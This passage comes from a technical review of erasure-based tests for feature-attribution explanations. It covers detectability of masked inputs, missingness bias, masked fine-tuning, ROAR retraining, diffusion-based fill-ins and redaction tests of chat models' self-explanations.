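| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 99.3% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Movies | Integrated gradients | 91.2% | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Movies | Attention | 93.3% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| MultiRC | Random | 82.3% | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| FEVER | Random | 91.5% | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

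The distances need a separate calculation, because the accuracy figures pool all three versions and two thirds of the texts are erased. Let $e$ be the detector's error rate, and assume that the test set has the same mix as the training set. In the worst case, every error falls on the originals and the texts with highlighted tokens deleted. These make up two thirds of the set, so the error rate on them is at most $1.5e$, and the total variation distance between them is at least $1 - 3e$. The true distance is probably larger, because some of the detector's errors confuse one kind of erased text with the other.

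The contrast is most striking on BoolQ, where the detector identified erased texts almost perfectly but the ordinary classifier's score fell by only 0.03. However, this classifier had an F1 of 58.4 on a task where guessing gives about 50, so it may have made little use of the passages. If so, deleting words from them would have little effect, whether or not the resulting text looked strange.

Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. The random explanations have identical comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on Movies and BoolQ, with and without the wrapper. The scores for attention and integrated gradients are also identical on FEVER and Evidence Inference, a dataset about clinical trials. The FEVER scores for random explanations are not repeated for another dataset, and the FEVER classifier was good, with an F1 of 90.7.

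The FEVER result also puts an upper limit on the ordinary classifier's average artifact. When the erased positions are random, natural completions get the same top scores on average as the original texts. A completion's score for the original class can't exceed its top score, so the average lost information can't be negative, and the average artifact is at most the whole drop, 0.04. The erased texts are equally detectable in the wrapped classifier's case, but almost all of its additional drop of 0.87 is artifact, because it gives nearly the same outputs as the ordinary classifier on natural texts and so loses nearly the same information.

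Larger artifacts could still cancel out in an average of 0.04, since an unfamiliar text can raise a score as well as lower it. Deleting a tenth of the tokens is also a mild change. When the test kept only a random tenth of the tokens, the ordinary classifier's score fell by 0.24 on FEVER and 0.39 on MultiRC, and the results don't show how much of those falls was artifact.

### Two models, the same kind of erasure

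Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 image classifiers, one with standard training and one trained with a newer procedure that used much heavier augmentation (altering the training images in many ways so that the network learns to handle variation). They erased patches of images and filled them with either the average colour of the dataset or a colour taken from the same image. The standard network quickly lost confidence in the original class, but the other still predicted it confidently when much of the image was gone.

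A detector takes only the images as input, so its accuracy would be the same for both networks and can't explain why they differed. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the second network had learned to ignore uninformative constant patches. They also warn against judging by eye whether an erased image is acceptable, because a person's judgement has no connection to the model.

They propose measuring each model's reaction with a reference-out-of-model-scope score. They compute it by erasing random patches, recording the model's probability for the original class, and averaging over different amounts of erasure. Despite the name, a high score is meant to indicate that erased images are within the model's scope.

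The weakness of this score is that it also falls when information is lost. In the earlier notation, it averages

$$f(\tilde{x}) = m(x_S) - \text{artifact}$$

over many masks. If only one patch of a dog photograph remains and a perfect generator fills in the rest, most results will show no dog. The score for "dog" will be low, as it should be, even though every image is natural. A blurred fill-in that leaves the dog recognisable will get a high score because it failed to remove the information. Blücher and colleagues themselves describe the score as tracking how much information about the original the model can still access.

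The score is more useful for comparing fill-ins on one model with the same patches erased. The completion average $m(x_S)$ is then the same for every fill-in, so any difference in score is a difference in artifact. Content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, consistently gave the highest scores for both networks. Average-colour patches therefore produced a larger artifact than generated content did, though generated content may still have produced one. The comparison between the two networks is less clear, because heavier augmentation may have led the second network to use more parts of the image, which would raise its completion average and reduce the information it lost.

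Erasing a given share of an image in many small patches should usually destroy less information than erasing it in a few large ones, because the surroundings of a small gap reveal more about what was there. Scores did rise as the patches got smaller when they were filled with generated content, but fell when they were filled with constant colours, and lost information is unlikely to explain the fall.

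The score also helped predict the outcome of pixel flipping. Blücher and colleagues ranked attribution methods under 40 set-ups and got 17 different rankings when they erased the most important patches first, and 23 when they erased the least important first. Their symmetric relevance gain combines both orders and reduces this disagreement. In set-ups with low scores, a random ranking of patches consistently beat established attribution methods.

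Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found a similar contrast between BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments. The two models had almost the same F1, 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa. The researchers replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for unknown words, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked highest, until the predicted class changed. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

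Each model's own attributions set the order of masking, so the two models received different texts. Still, most of BERT's changes look artificial. About 91% of the comments in the dataset were harmless, and BERT changed its prediction on 91% of the comments tested. If the same share of the tested comments was harmless, at least four fifths of them were harmless comments that BERT relabelled as toxic once enough words were masked. As Crothers and colleagues point out, removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. When hardly any words are left, most natural ways to fill the gaps are harmless too.

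The artifact can also raise a score. In one of their examples, a film-review classifier gave the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" a score of 0.991 for "positive". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced the score to 0.717. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 0.948, although the only word left was "words". That word alone can hardly justify such a high score, so the final drop of 0.043 understates what the erased words contributed.

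### Missingness bias

Sometimes erasure consistently pushes a model toward particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this missingness bias. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword, and the network seems to have treated the pattern of erasure as an object. In one example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

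Lost information can't easily explain this. With random masks, the effect of lost information on the probability of any fixed class averages to zero, so a rise in the average probability of "maze" would be entirely an artifact. Jain and colleagues instead counted how often each class was the top prediction, and those counts can shift for a legitimate reason. If 60% of scans are healthy, an ideal model assigns "healthy" a probability of 0.6 for a completely blank scan, so "healthy" is the top prediction for every blank scan. But the ResNet's predictions for intact images were spread roughly evenly over the classes, so base rates don't explain a shift towards "maze".

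The network's predictions changed rapidly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which supports the same conclusion. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, most of the new predictions were unrelated in meaning to the original class.

Because of this bias, an erasure test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random ranking. The researchers erased the top patches from four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, LIME explanations of a second ResNet-50 and of a different kind of network, and a random order. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. The bias also affected LIME itself. When the researchers varied the fill-in among eight colours, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours only slightly better than random selections would.

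The other kind of network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches and can run with some of them left out. A detector can recognise half an image as easily when patches are absent as when they are black, since it only has to count them. Yet the transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the old one (sea slug instead of flatworm). Its own LIME explanation also did best in the erasure test, while the random ranking changed few predictions. The ResNet and the transformer differ in more than how they handle erased patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of black patches, but it does show that a network can receive obviously incomplete images without serious bias.

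Medical models have the same problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) reports that a transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant parts of the image. The tumour was still visible, and would be in most realistic ways of filling in the covered parts, so the change is almost certainly an artifact of the masking. Masking still skewed predictions towards "healthy" when the researchers avoided covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

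Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random erasure. If $p_c$ is the share of natural inputs for which it predicts class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of erased ones, the measure is

$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The measure is zero when the shares are unchanged. With two classes, a move from an even split to 80% "healthy" gives 0.19 (using natural logarithms). Because the measure counts the top-scoring class for each input, it can penalise an ideal model that predicts the most common class when it has little evidence. It also misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of tumours labelled as healthy and healthy scans labelled as tumours.

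They found the bias in image, language and tabular models. A linear adjustment to a model's outputs, fitted without changing the model, removed much of the bias. The adjustment uses only the model's outputs, so it can't recover information they have lost. If it restores the original predictions for individual inputs, the erased versions of those inputs still contained enough information, and the model had responded to them badly.

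### Detectable shifts that do little harm

Research on changing data offers a broader comparison. It studies complete inputs from a different population and usually measures harm by lost accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies two recent models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets with a known shift. It calls a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points.

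The next table covers four datasets with harmless shifts. Its last column gives the range of AUC across three detectors that measure how far new data lies from the original data.

| Dataset | Original population | New population | Change in accuracy (points) | AUC of three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | Emergency admissions | Elective admissions | +2.3 | 1.00 |
| Bank marketing | Calls in May–August 2008 | Calls in October–November 2008 | −4.4 | 0.99–1.00 |
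| Credit default | University education | Graduate school | −2.8 | 1.00 |
| Folktables (census income) | Not stated here | Not stated here | −3.1 | 0.93–1.00 |

The detectors scored batches of 128 records, and a shift is much easier to detect in a batch than in a single record. If one feature shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best possible detector is right about a single record only 55% of the time, but the average of that feature over 128 records gives an AUC of 0.98. So the AUC for batches can be near-perfect even when the distance between individual records is small, and a small distance would by itself explain why accuracy hardly changed. That explanation is less likely for the bank data, because Lehman Brothers collapsed between the two periods and the interest rates recorded with each call changed abruptly, so a single record is probably enough to identify its period.

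Two other detectors, which relied on the model's own confidence, were less sensitive. Their AUC was below 0.9 in four of eight cases, and as low as 0.72, although Nguyen and colleagues describe all five detectors as reaching 0.9. The lower figures make sense if the model reacted only weakly to the shift.

The researchers also explain why the detectability of a shift doesn't determine how much it harms a model. A model's accuracy changes only if the share of cases it gets wrong changes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, and a shift moves a tenth of the population to other kinds of case. Accuracy falls by 10 points if they move from cases it gets right to cases it gets wrong, rises by 10 if they move the other way, and stays the same if they move between cases it gets right. The total variation distance can be 0.10 in all three situations.

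The same reasoning applies to score drops, since erasure lowers the average score only if it moves inputs to regions where the model gives lower scores. The comparison is limited, though, because elective patients are real patients and a model may have learned rules that suit them too, whereas no natural review contains fifty mask tokens. Good performance on natural data therefore gives less reason to expect a sensible response to erased reviews.

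### How much a detection adds to the evidence

Suppose that a researcher has a score drop and wants to know whether it is mostly artifactual or mostly sound, meaning due to lost information. A detector then recognises the erased inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{artifactual} \mid \text{detected})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{detected})} = \frac{P(\text{artifactual})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{detected} \mid \text{artifactual})}{P(\text{detected} \mid \text{sound})}$$

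The last fraction determines how much a detection should change the estimated probability that a drop is artifactual. If detectors succeed in 99% of tests with artifactual drops and 95% of tests with sound ones (invented figures), the fraction is 1.04. A researcher who thought the two kinds of drop equally likely should then raise the probability of an artifactual drop from 50% to 51%.

None of these studies measured that fraction for erasure tests, but the results of Nguyen and colleagues support a similar calculation for shifts in tabular data. The table shows each detector's average alarm rate over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, with thresholds that allow false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches.

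| Detector | What it uses | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from the original data | 86% | 86% | 1.0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Distance from the original data | 94% | 83% | 1.1 |
| Maximum probability | The model's confidence | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| CALD, with TabICL | The model's response to brief retraining | 95% | 43% | 2.2 |

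An alarm from the nearest-neighbour detector was no evidence of harm, because it was just as common when the shift was harmless. The two detectors that used the model's behaviour did better. CALD, the researchers' own method, briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on known cases. Its figures may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose its learning rate using data that included the known shifts. All four ratios are rough because each group had only seven datasets.

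Erasure tests with a mask token are a more extreme case, because a detector can recognize every erased text by the token, whether the drop is artifactual or sound. The fraction is exactly 1, so a detection doesn't change the odds that the drop is artifactual. It can change them only if a good detector sometimes misses the fill-in, and misses it more often when the drop is sound.

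## Does detectability matter if the model was trained on erased inputs?

Detectability matters much less if the model was trained on erased inputs. A mask token always makes an erased review detectable, but a model trained on thousands of masked reviews can learn to score them based on the remaining words. In the earlier film review, 0.2 of the 0.3 drop was an artifact, because the masked review scored 0.4 and its natural completions averaged 0.6. Suppose that further training on masked reviews raises the classifier's score for this one to 0.6 without changing its scores for ordinary reviews. The artifact disappears, and the remaining drop of 0.1 is all lost information. A detector still recognises the masked review with perfect accuracy, because the review has not changed.

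### Unlike natural inputs, or unlike the training data

An input can be off-distribution relative to natural data or to the model's training data. No user would write a masked review, but it is an ordinary input for a model trained on masked reviews. A natural review full of new slang may resemble nothing in the training data. A detector that compares natural with erased inputs measures only how much the erased inputs differ from natural ones. The artifact in the score drop depends more on how they differ from the training data, because training determines how the model responds.

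Comparing erased inputs with the training data can still mislead when only some of the training data was erased. Suppose half of the training reviews are intact and half have random words masked, and all the test reviews are masked in the same way as the second half. A detector that labels every review with a mask token "test" and every other review "training" is right about all the test reviews and half of the training reviews. Its accuracy is 75%, even though half of the model's training reviews were like the test reviews. Comparing the test reviews with only the masked training reviews avoids this problem, because no detector can then beat 50%.

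Theory also suggests that training on random masks should work. By Covert and colleagues' theorem, an ideal model trained this way outputs the completion average. The masks must be independent of the data during training, but the output is still correct when an attribution method picks the mask at test time, because an ideal model has learned the right average for every set of kept words. The pattern of gaps also cannot leak the label, because it carried no information about the label in training.

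Real networks only approximate this ideal. A random mask rarely removes every word of praise while leaving everything else, so the reviews an erasure test produces may still be rare in training.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tried this kind of training with RoBERTa. Masked language models like RoBERTa are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, whereas an erasure test can mask up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning for a classification task can also undo what the model learned about the mask token.

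Their method changes only the fine-tuning. Half the texts in each training batch stay intact. For each of the others, the program picks a random rate between 0% and 100%, masks roughly that share of the tokens at random, and keeps the correct label. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets, including film reviews, medical notes and questions about short passages.

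Accuracy on intact text did not fall, and on some datasets it rose slightly. Masking every training text instead of half of them reduced accuracy and often made training unstable. The main drawback was longer training, with up to about twice as many passes over the data. Training was also sometimes unstable on two synthetic reasoning tasks, in up to three of five runs.

The researchers then masked every token, which left only the length of the text. A model should still do at least as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but matched it after masked fine-tuning. Lost information cannot explain the shortfall, because the baseline uses no information about the text.

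With partly masked texts, nobody knows how accurate the model should be. The researchers therefore used a statistical test named MaSF, which other researchers had developed for images:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on validation texts, masked in the same way as the training texts, and record its internal values at every layer. For each internal dimension, keep the largest value across the tokens.
2. Mask a test text according to an attribution method, run the model on it, and calculate how extreme each of its values is compared with the record. This gives one p-value per dimension.
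3. Combine the p-values within each layer and then across layers, using methods that allow for the large number of comparisons. The result is one p-value for the text.
4. Combine the p-values of all the test texts in the same way.

They repeated this for masks chosen by each attribution method. After masked fine-tuning, the test consistently found nothing unusual about the masked texts. This was not true after ordinary fine-tuning, with the partial exception of BoolQ, perhaps because its training set is small and the model had not completely forgotten the mask token. On a few datasets, fully masked texts failed the test even after masked fine-tuning, although the model's accuracy on them was as good as it should be. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because the record contained few almost fully masked texts.

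MaSF is more relevant to the artifact than an ordinary detector because it uses the model's internal values to compare erased texts with texts like those the model was trained on. But the researchers stress that passing the test is not proof. MaSF first examines each dimension separately, so an unusual combination of ordinary values could pass. Familiar internal values also don't guarantee a sensible score.

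Attribution methods scored very differently on the erasure tests. The tests masked the top-ranked tokens in steps of 10%, and the score was the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On sentences from film reviews, integrated gradients scored 13.7 when it ranked tokens by the size of their contribution and 31.8 when it ranked them by how much they supported the prediction. A method that masks one token at a time and records the change scored 51.6, and a search for the most damaging order of masking scored 56.4.

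Methods that query the model on masked text should benefit if the model was trained on masked text. However, part of the search's 56.4, the highest score, may be an artifact. The test measures almost exactly what the search maximises. The search also tries a great many masks and may find some that the model handles badly, and training on random masks gives little protection against that.

### Retraining only for the test

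Training on erased inputs is an older idea, but at first researchers trained new models only to grade explanations. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, erased the top-ranked pixels in shares ranging from 10% to 90%, and trained new networks on the result. They judged an attribution method to be better if accuracy fell further. With 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs, they needed 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

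Surprisingly, plain gradients, integrated gradients and the related method guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, and no better than an edge filter that ignores the model. So either these popular methods were poor or the test was misleading.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test was misleading. A new network can exploit what the original ignored or used differently, and their main example is features with negative attributions.

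Suppose one patch of a kite raises a network's raw score for "kite" by 1 and its raw score for the closest rival, "parachute", by 3. The network converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the patch lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative attribution, even though it shows part of the kite. ROAR erases the highest-ranked features first, so it leaves this patch in place. A new network trained on the erased images learns to recognise kites from such patches, and its accuracy stays high. ROAR therefore scores the attribution poorly, even though the attribution correctly describes the original network.

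Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them, and updating the explained network instead of training a new one. Their fastest version retrains only the last layer, on 10% of the data and for 10% of the usual number of passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

On three small image datasets with 90% of the features erased, three gradient-based methods did worse than random under ROAR. When the researchers kept the highest-ranked features instead, integrated gradients came first every time. They regard this as a success because theory predicted that order. But a test that is judged by its agreement with theory can't then be used to check that theory. The expected order also did not hold in one of their larger experiments, which measured the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing the top-ranked features. Integrated gradients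 scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on a transformer, and the researchers blamed this on the attribution method rather than the test.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give more direct evidence against ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. It often improved the ROAR scores anyway, and blurrier maps tended to score better.

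### Random masks and milder erasure

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on inputs erased with random masks that don't depend on any explanation. This keeps the masks from leaking the label and lets one fine-tuned copy serve every attribution method. The test erases only a random part of the highlighted features, and never more than a fixed share of the whole input, so the erased inputs stay close to those used in fine-tuning.

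The check on the method adds increasing amounts of noise to an attribution to make a series of progressively worse versions. A good test should rank these versions in their known order. The table shows the correlation between that order and the one each test produced when it erased the top-ranked features. A value of −1 is perfect, and +1 means the order was exactly reversed.

| Images | Attribution method | ROAR | Partial erasure, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
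|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | GradCAM | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GradCAM | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The noisiest GradCAM maps on CIFAR-100 scored best under ROAR. On Tiny ImageNet, ROAR also did much worse with GradCAM than an erasure test without retraining, which reached −0.97.

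These results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. In three of the four cases, erasing fewer features was enough for a perfect order. F-Fidelity did better in the fourth, but it also limits the total amount erased, so the gain may not come from fine-tuning. The same is true of its advantage on boiler sensor readings. When the tests erased the lowest-ranked features (where +1 is perfect), F-Fidelity reached 0.86, compared with 0.53 for partial erasure alone and 0.36 for ROAR.

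### Which model does the test describe?

The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the erased pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is plausible, but if accuracy doesn't fall, the erased pixels may still have been informative to the original model, as the earlier example with sixteen features showed. A copy fine-tuned on random masks is closer to the original, but fine-tuning may still have changed which features it uses.

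The objection no longer applies if the owner trains the model on erased inputs before deploying it. People then use the same model that the attribution method explains and the erasure test evaluates. Madsen and colleagues intend their method to be used this way.

Brocki and Chung (2023) do the same for images in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. They train a network once, setting random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches, and use that network in every later test. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on photographs of food, and from 93.0% to 92.7% on the small images of CIFAR-10.

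They then erased pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured the area between the two score curves. A random ranking scores 0. For the food photographs, training on erased images raised the score of integrated gradients from 11.6 to 67.7 when the method distinguished evidence for a class from evidence against it. When the method ranked pixels only by the size of their contribution, the score rose from 22.6 to 29.4. Distinguishing the two kinds of evidence therefore lowered the score in the network trained without erased images and raised it in the network trained with them.

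The curves suggest why. Pixels with negative attributions count as evidence against the predicted class, so erasing them should raise its score. It did in the network trained on erased images, but in the ordinary network the score fell immediately, probably because the zeros disrupted the network. But the two networks may also rely on different pixels, as in the earlier comparison of two ResNet-50s, so the rise from 11.6 to 67.7 doesn't measure the artifact in the ordinary network.

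Training on one kind of erasure may not prepare a model for another. Brocki and Chung also tried a standard technique that covers a random rectangle in the training images, and the score still fell immediately when they erased the pixels with negative attributions. They warn that training on random erasures probably protects a model only against random erasures, and suggest additional training on erasures designed to mislead it. The erasures used in training should therefore match those used in the test in their fill-in, the amount erased and the shape of the gaps.

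An outside auditor can't use this approach on a finished model. The owner has to plan for it and, at least with images, may have to accept slightly lower accuracy.

### Chat models and redacted text

Researchers test chat models' explanations of their own answers by redacting text. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families to classify texts and list the words anyone would need to classify them. They replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and gave the text to the same model in a new conversation. They told the model that words might be redacted and that it could answer "unknown". They counted an explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text.

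The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The larger Llama 2 model gave faithful lists for two of the four tasks, but not for film reviews. Mistral, a much smaller model, did far better than all the others on film reviews.

A changed answer in this test can have the same two causes as a score drop. A model may answer "unknown" because the decisive words are gone, or because the redaction marks and the prompt suggest that something important is missing. Redacting the same number of random words would show how often the marks alone lead to this answer.

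Madsen and colleagues considered whether redacted text might be off-distribution for these models. In another version of the test, they had the models write the redacted text themselves, arguing that text a model generates must be in-distribution for it. Both versions gave similar results, so they conclude that the redaction marks caused no problems.

The argument is weak because a model can follow an instruction to write something rare in its training data, such as a film review without the letter "e". Both versions also use the same marks, so any artifact from the marks would affect both, and the results would still agree.

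Outsiders seldom know how much redacted text was in a model's training data. A chat model has probably seen redacted court filings and government records, but those usually hide names and other sensitive details, so a model that learned from them may not treat a redaction mark in a film review as a missing opinion. An outsider can still repeat the simplest check from the RoBERTa experiments, which is to redact every word and see whether the model answers "unknown".

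Training can also raise the scores of self-explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) redacted each word of a text in turn to find the one whose redaction lowered the model's score most. They then trained the model to name that word as its explanation. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of explanations that passed a redaction test on short social-media posts rose from 12% to 30%. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead had almost no effect.

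This training differs from masked fine-tuning because the added examples teach the model to explain its answers, not to classify redacted texts. The model learns to name words whose redaction changes its score, whether the change comes from lost information or from the redaction mark. In either case, we would expect a higher score on a redaction test.

A more convincing result came from training models to explain a prediction by changing one word so that the prediction flips, with no redaction mark in the edited text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the success rate on the same posts rose from 30% to 60%. The training examples again came from words found by redaction, so redaction had found words that also matter in ordinary sentences.

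Some recent work avoids redaction marks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model's own edits change its decision, and finds that larger models' edits do so more often. Such an edit replaces one piece of evidence with another, so it shows that the model is sensitive to a word but not how much the original word contributed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

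A chat model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason why existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. If a model changes its answer 5% of the time when the text hasn't changed, about 5% of useless explanations will pass a one-run redaction test by chance.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) uses erasure to improve explanations rather than to test them. The method removes the parts of a question that the model's explanation left out, to reduce hidden influences on the answer. If the final answer comes from the shortened question, then people are using the model on shortened questions, and its behaviour on those questions needs explaining even though a detector could still tell them from the originals.

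## Does a replacement that is hard to detect make the score trustworthy?

A fill-in that is hard to detect makes a score drop more credible, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is trustworthy. In the ideal case, even the best possible detector can't tell the fill-ins from natural completions of the same kept features, and the average artifact is then zero. Studies that use generated fill-ins offer weaker evidence, such as images that look convincing or a low score from a detector that wasn't trained for the task. Fill-ins that are hard to detect can still cause a large drop, as randomly swapping whole reviews showed. A realistic fill-in can also restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove, or add evidence for another class.

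### Filling gaps with a generator

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, asked which part of an image would most change a classifier's decision if the classifier had not seen it. They approximated the completion average by filling that part with samples from a generative model trained to complete photographs.

They compared filling erased areas using generators with filling them using grey, blur or random colours. With the simpler fills, more of the area marked as important lay outside the hand-drawn box around the object. They took this as a sign of artifacts, but it is only a rough sign, because the classifier may in fact use the background.

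### How FUD works

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces FUD, an erasure test based on a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The test works as follows for each photograph.

1. Keep the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and replace the rest with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise.
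3. Copy the kept pixels back from the original, then repeat from step 2.
4. In the last 5% of the steps, also nudge the image away from the original class, using the studied classifier's gradient (the direction in which small pixel changes alter its output fastest).
5. Run the classifier on the finished image and record its score for the original class.

The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the lowest-ranked. This is a form of sufficiency test, because a good attribution should keep the score high for as long as possible. Step 4 includes the nudge because a generator given a cat's ears may fill in the rest of the cat, and the score would then reflect the generated pixels as well as the kept ones.

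Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 photographs with a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and eleven attribution methods. They measured how natural the resulting images were without asking people to judge them. They define in-distribution relative to the studied model and accept that heavily erased images may look odd to a human.

Their main evidence comes from an energy detector, which computes one number from the classifier's raw outputs and treats some values as signs of an unfamiliar image. The table gives the detector's AUC (0.5 is chance) for three fill-ins. ROAD, a method by Rong and colleagues, fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels.

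| Fill-in | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect, but an AUC of 0.69 is still well above chance. The total variation distance is at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUC})}$, which gives 0.21 here. It could be much larger, because the energy detector was not trained to recognise FUD's images. Even for zeroed images, the detector's AUC was only 0.90, although a program that counted exactly black pixels would recognise almost all of them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also found that a detector trained on other samples missed some generated records that a detector trained on them caught.

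Zhu and colleagues also measured how smoothly the score fell as they removed more pixels, with 1 meaning a perfectly steady decline. For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, smoothness rose from 0.22 with zeros to 0.69 with FUD. They interpret a smooth decline as a sign of reliability, but nudging an ever larger area away from the original class would also tend to produce one, whether or not the attribution was good.

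The nudge has a further cost. It follows from their equations that an ideal version of FUD would choose each natural completion with a probability proportional to how common it is, divided by its score for the original class. Its average score would then be

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,1/f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]}$$

This is the harmonic mean of the completions' scores, and it is never higher than their ordinary average. Suppose two completions are equally common and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The completion average is 0.5, but ideal FUD would give 0.18, so the artifact is 0.32 even though both completions are ordinary photographs. The real procedure applies the nudge only near the end, so the size of its effect could be quite different.

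FUD also changed the ranking of attribution methods. ISA ranked first of the eleven methods in the usual insertion test, which adds the top-ranked pixels to a blank image, but tenth under FUD. Zhu and colleagues consider the new ranking more trustworthy. They may be right, but the experiments include no attribution of known quality to check the ranking against.

### What other researchers count as in-distribution

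Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the top-ranked 10% to 50% of an image, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt. If the classifier labels a photograph "goose", with "swan" as runner-up, the generator repaints the patches that the explanation marked, using the prompt "swan". The explanation gets credit if the prediction changes to "swan". They stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object.

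The evidence given for the test includes example images and the distance between real attributions and a random ranking. For a ResNet-50, that distance was 0.49 with repainting, 0.43 with blur and 0.26 with deleted pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a vision transformer, blur did slightly better (0.59, against 0.57 for repainting). A clear distance from random is desirable, but it doesn't establish that the repainted images are natural. In a study with 22 participants, people preferred the attributions that the new test ranked first, but they compared attribution maps and did not judge the repainted images.

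Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, do something similar for autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it and usually aren't trained on mask tokens. They train other language models as editors. An editor receives a different label and a text with its top-ranked 10% of tokens masked, then fills the gaps to fit that label. If the studied model's answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. The best attribution needs the fewest changes to the text to change the answer.

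Their evidence is the likelihood of the edited text under the studied model, Gemma-2b. They counted a text as off-distribution if its likelihood under the model was lower than that of 99% of 200 original sentences. For a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, 1% to 11% of the editors' texts were off-distribution in the film-review results for three attribution methods, compared with 93% to 99% of the texts with mask tokens.

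But for a version fine-tuned on the reviews, texts with mask tokens crossed the cut-off at most 0.5% of the time. A detector could recognise all of them by the mask token, so passing this test is weak evidence that a replacement is hard to detect. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low rate to fine-tuning, which they say makes a model insensitive to style. The cut-off is also lenient, because it misses oddly phrased text that is no less likely than the rarest 1% of real sentences.

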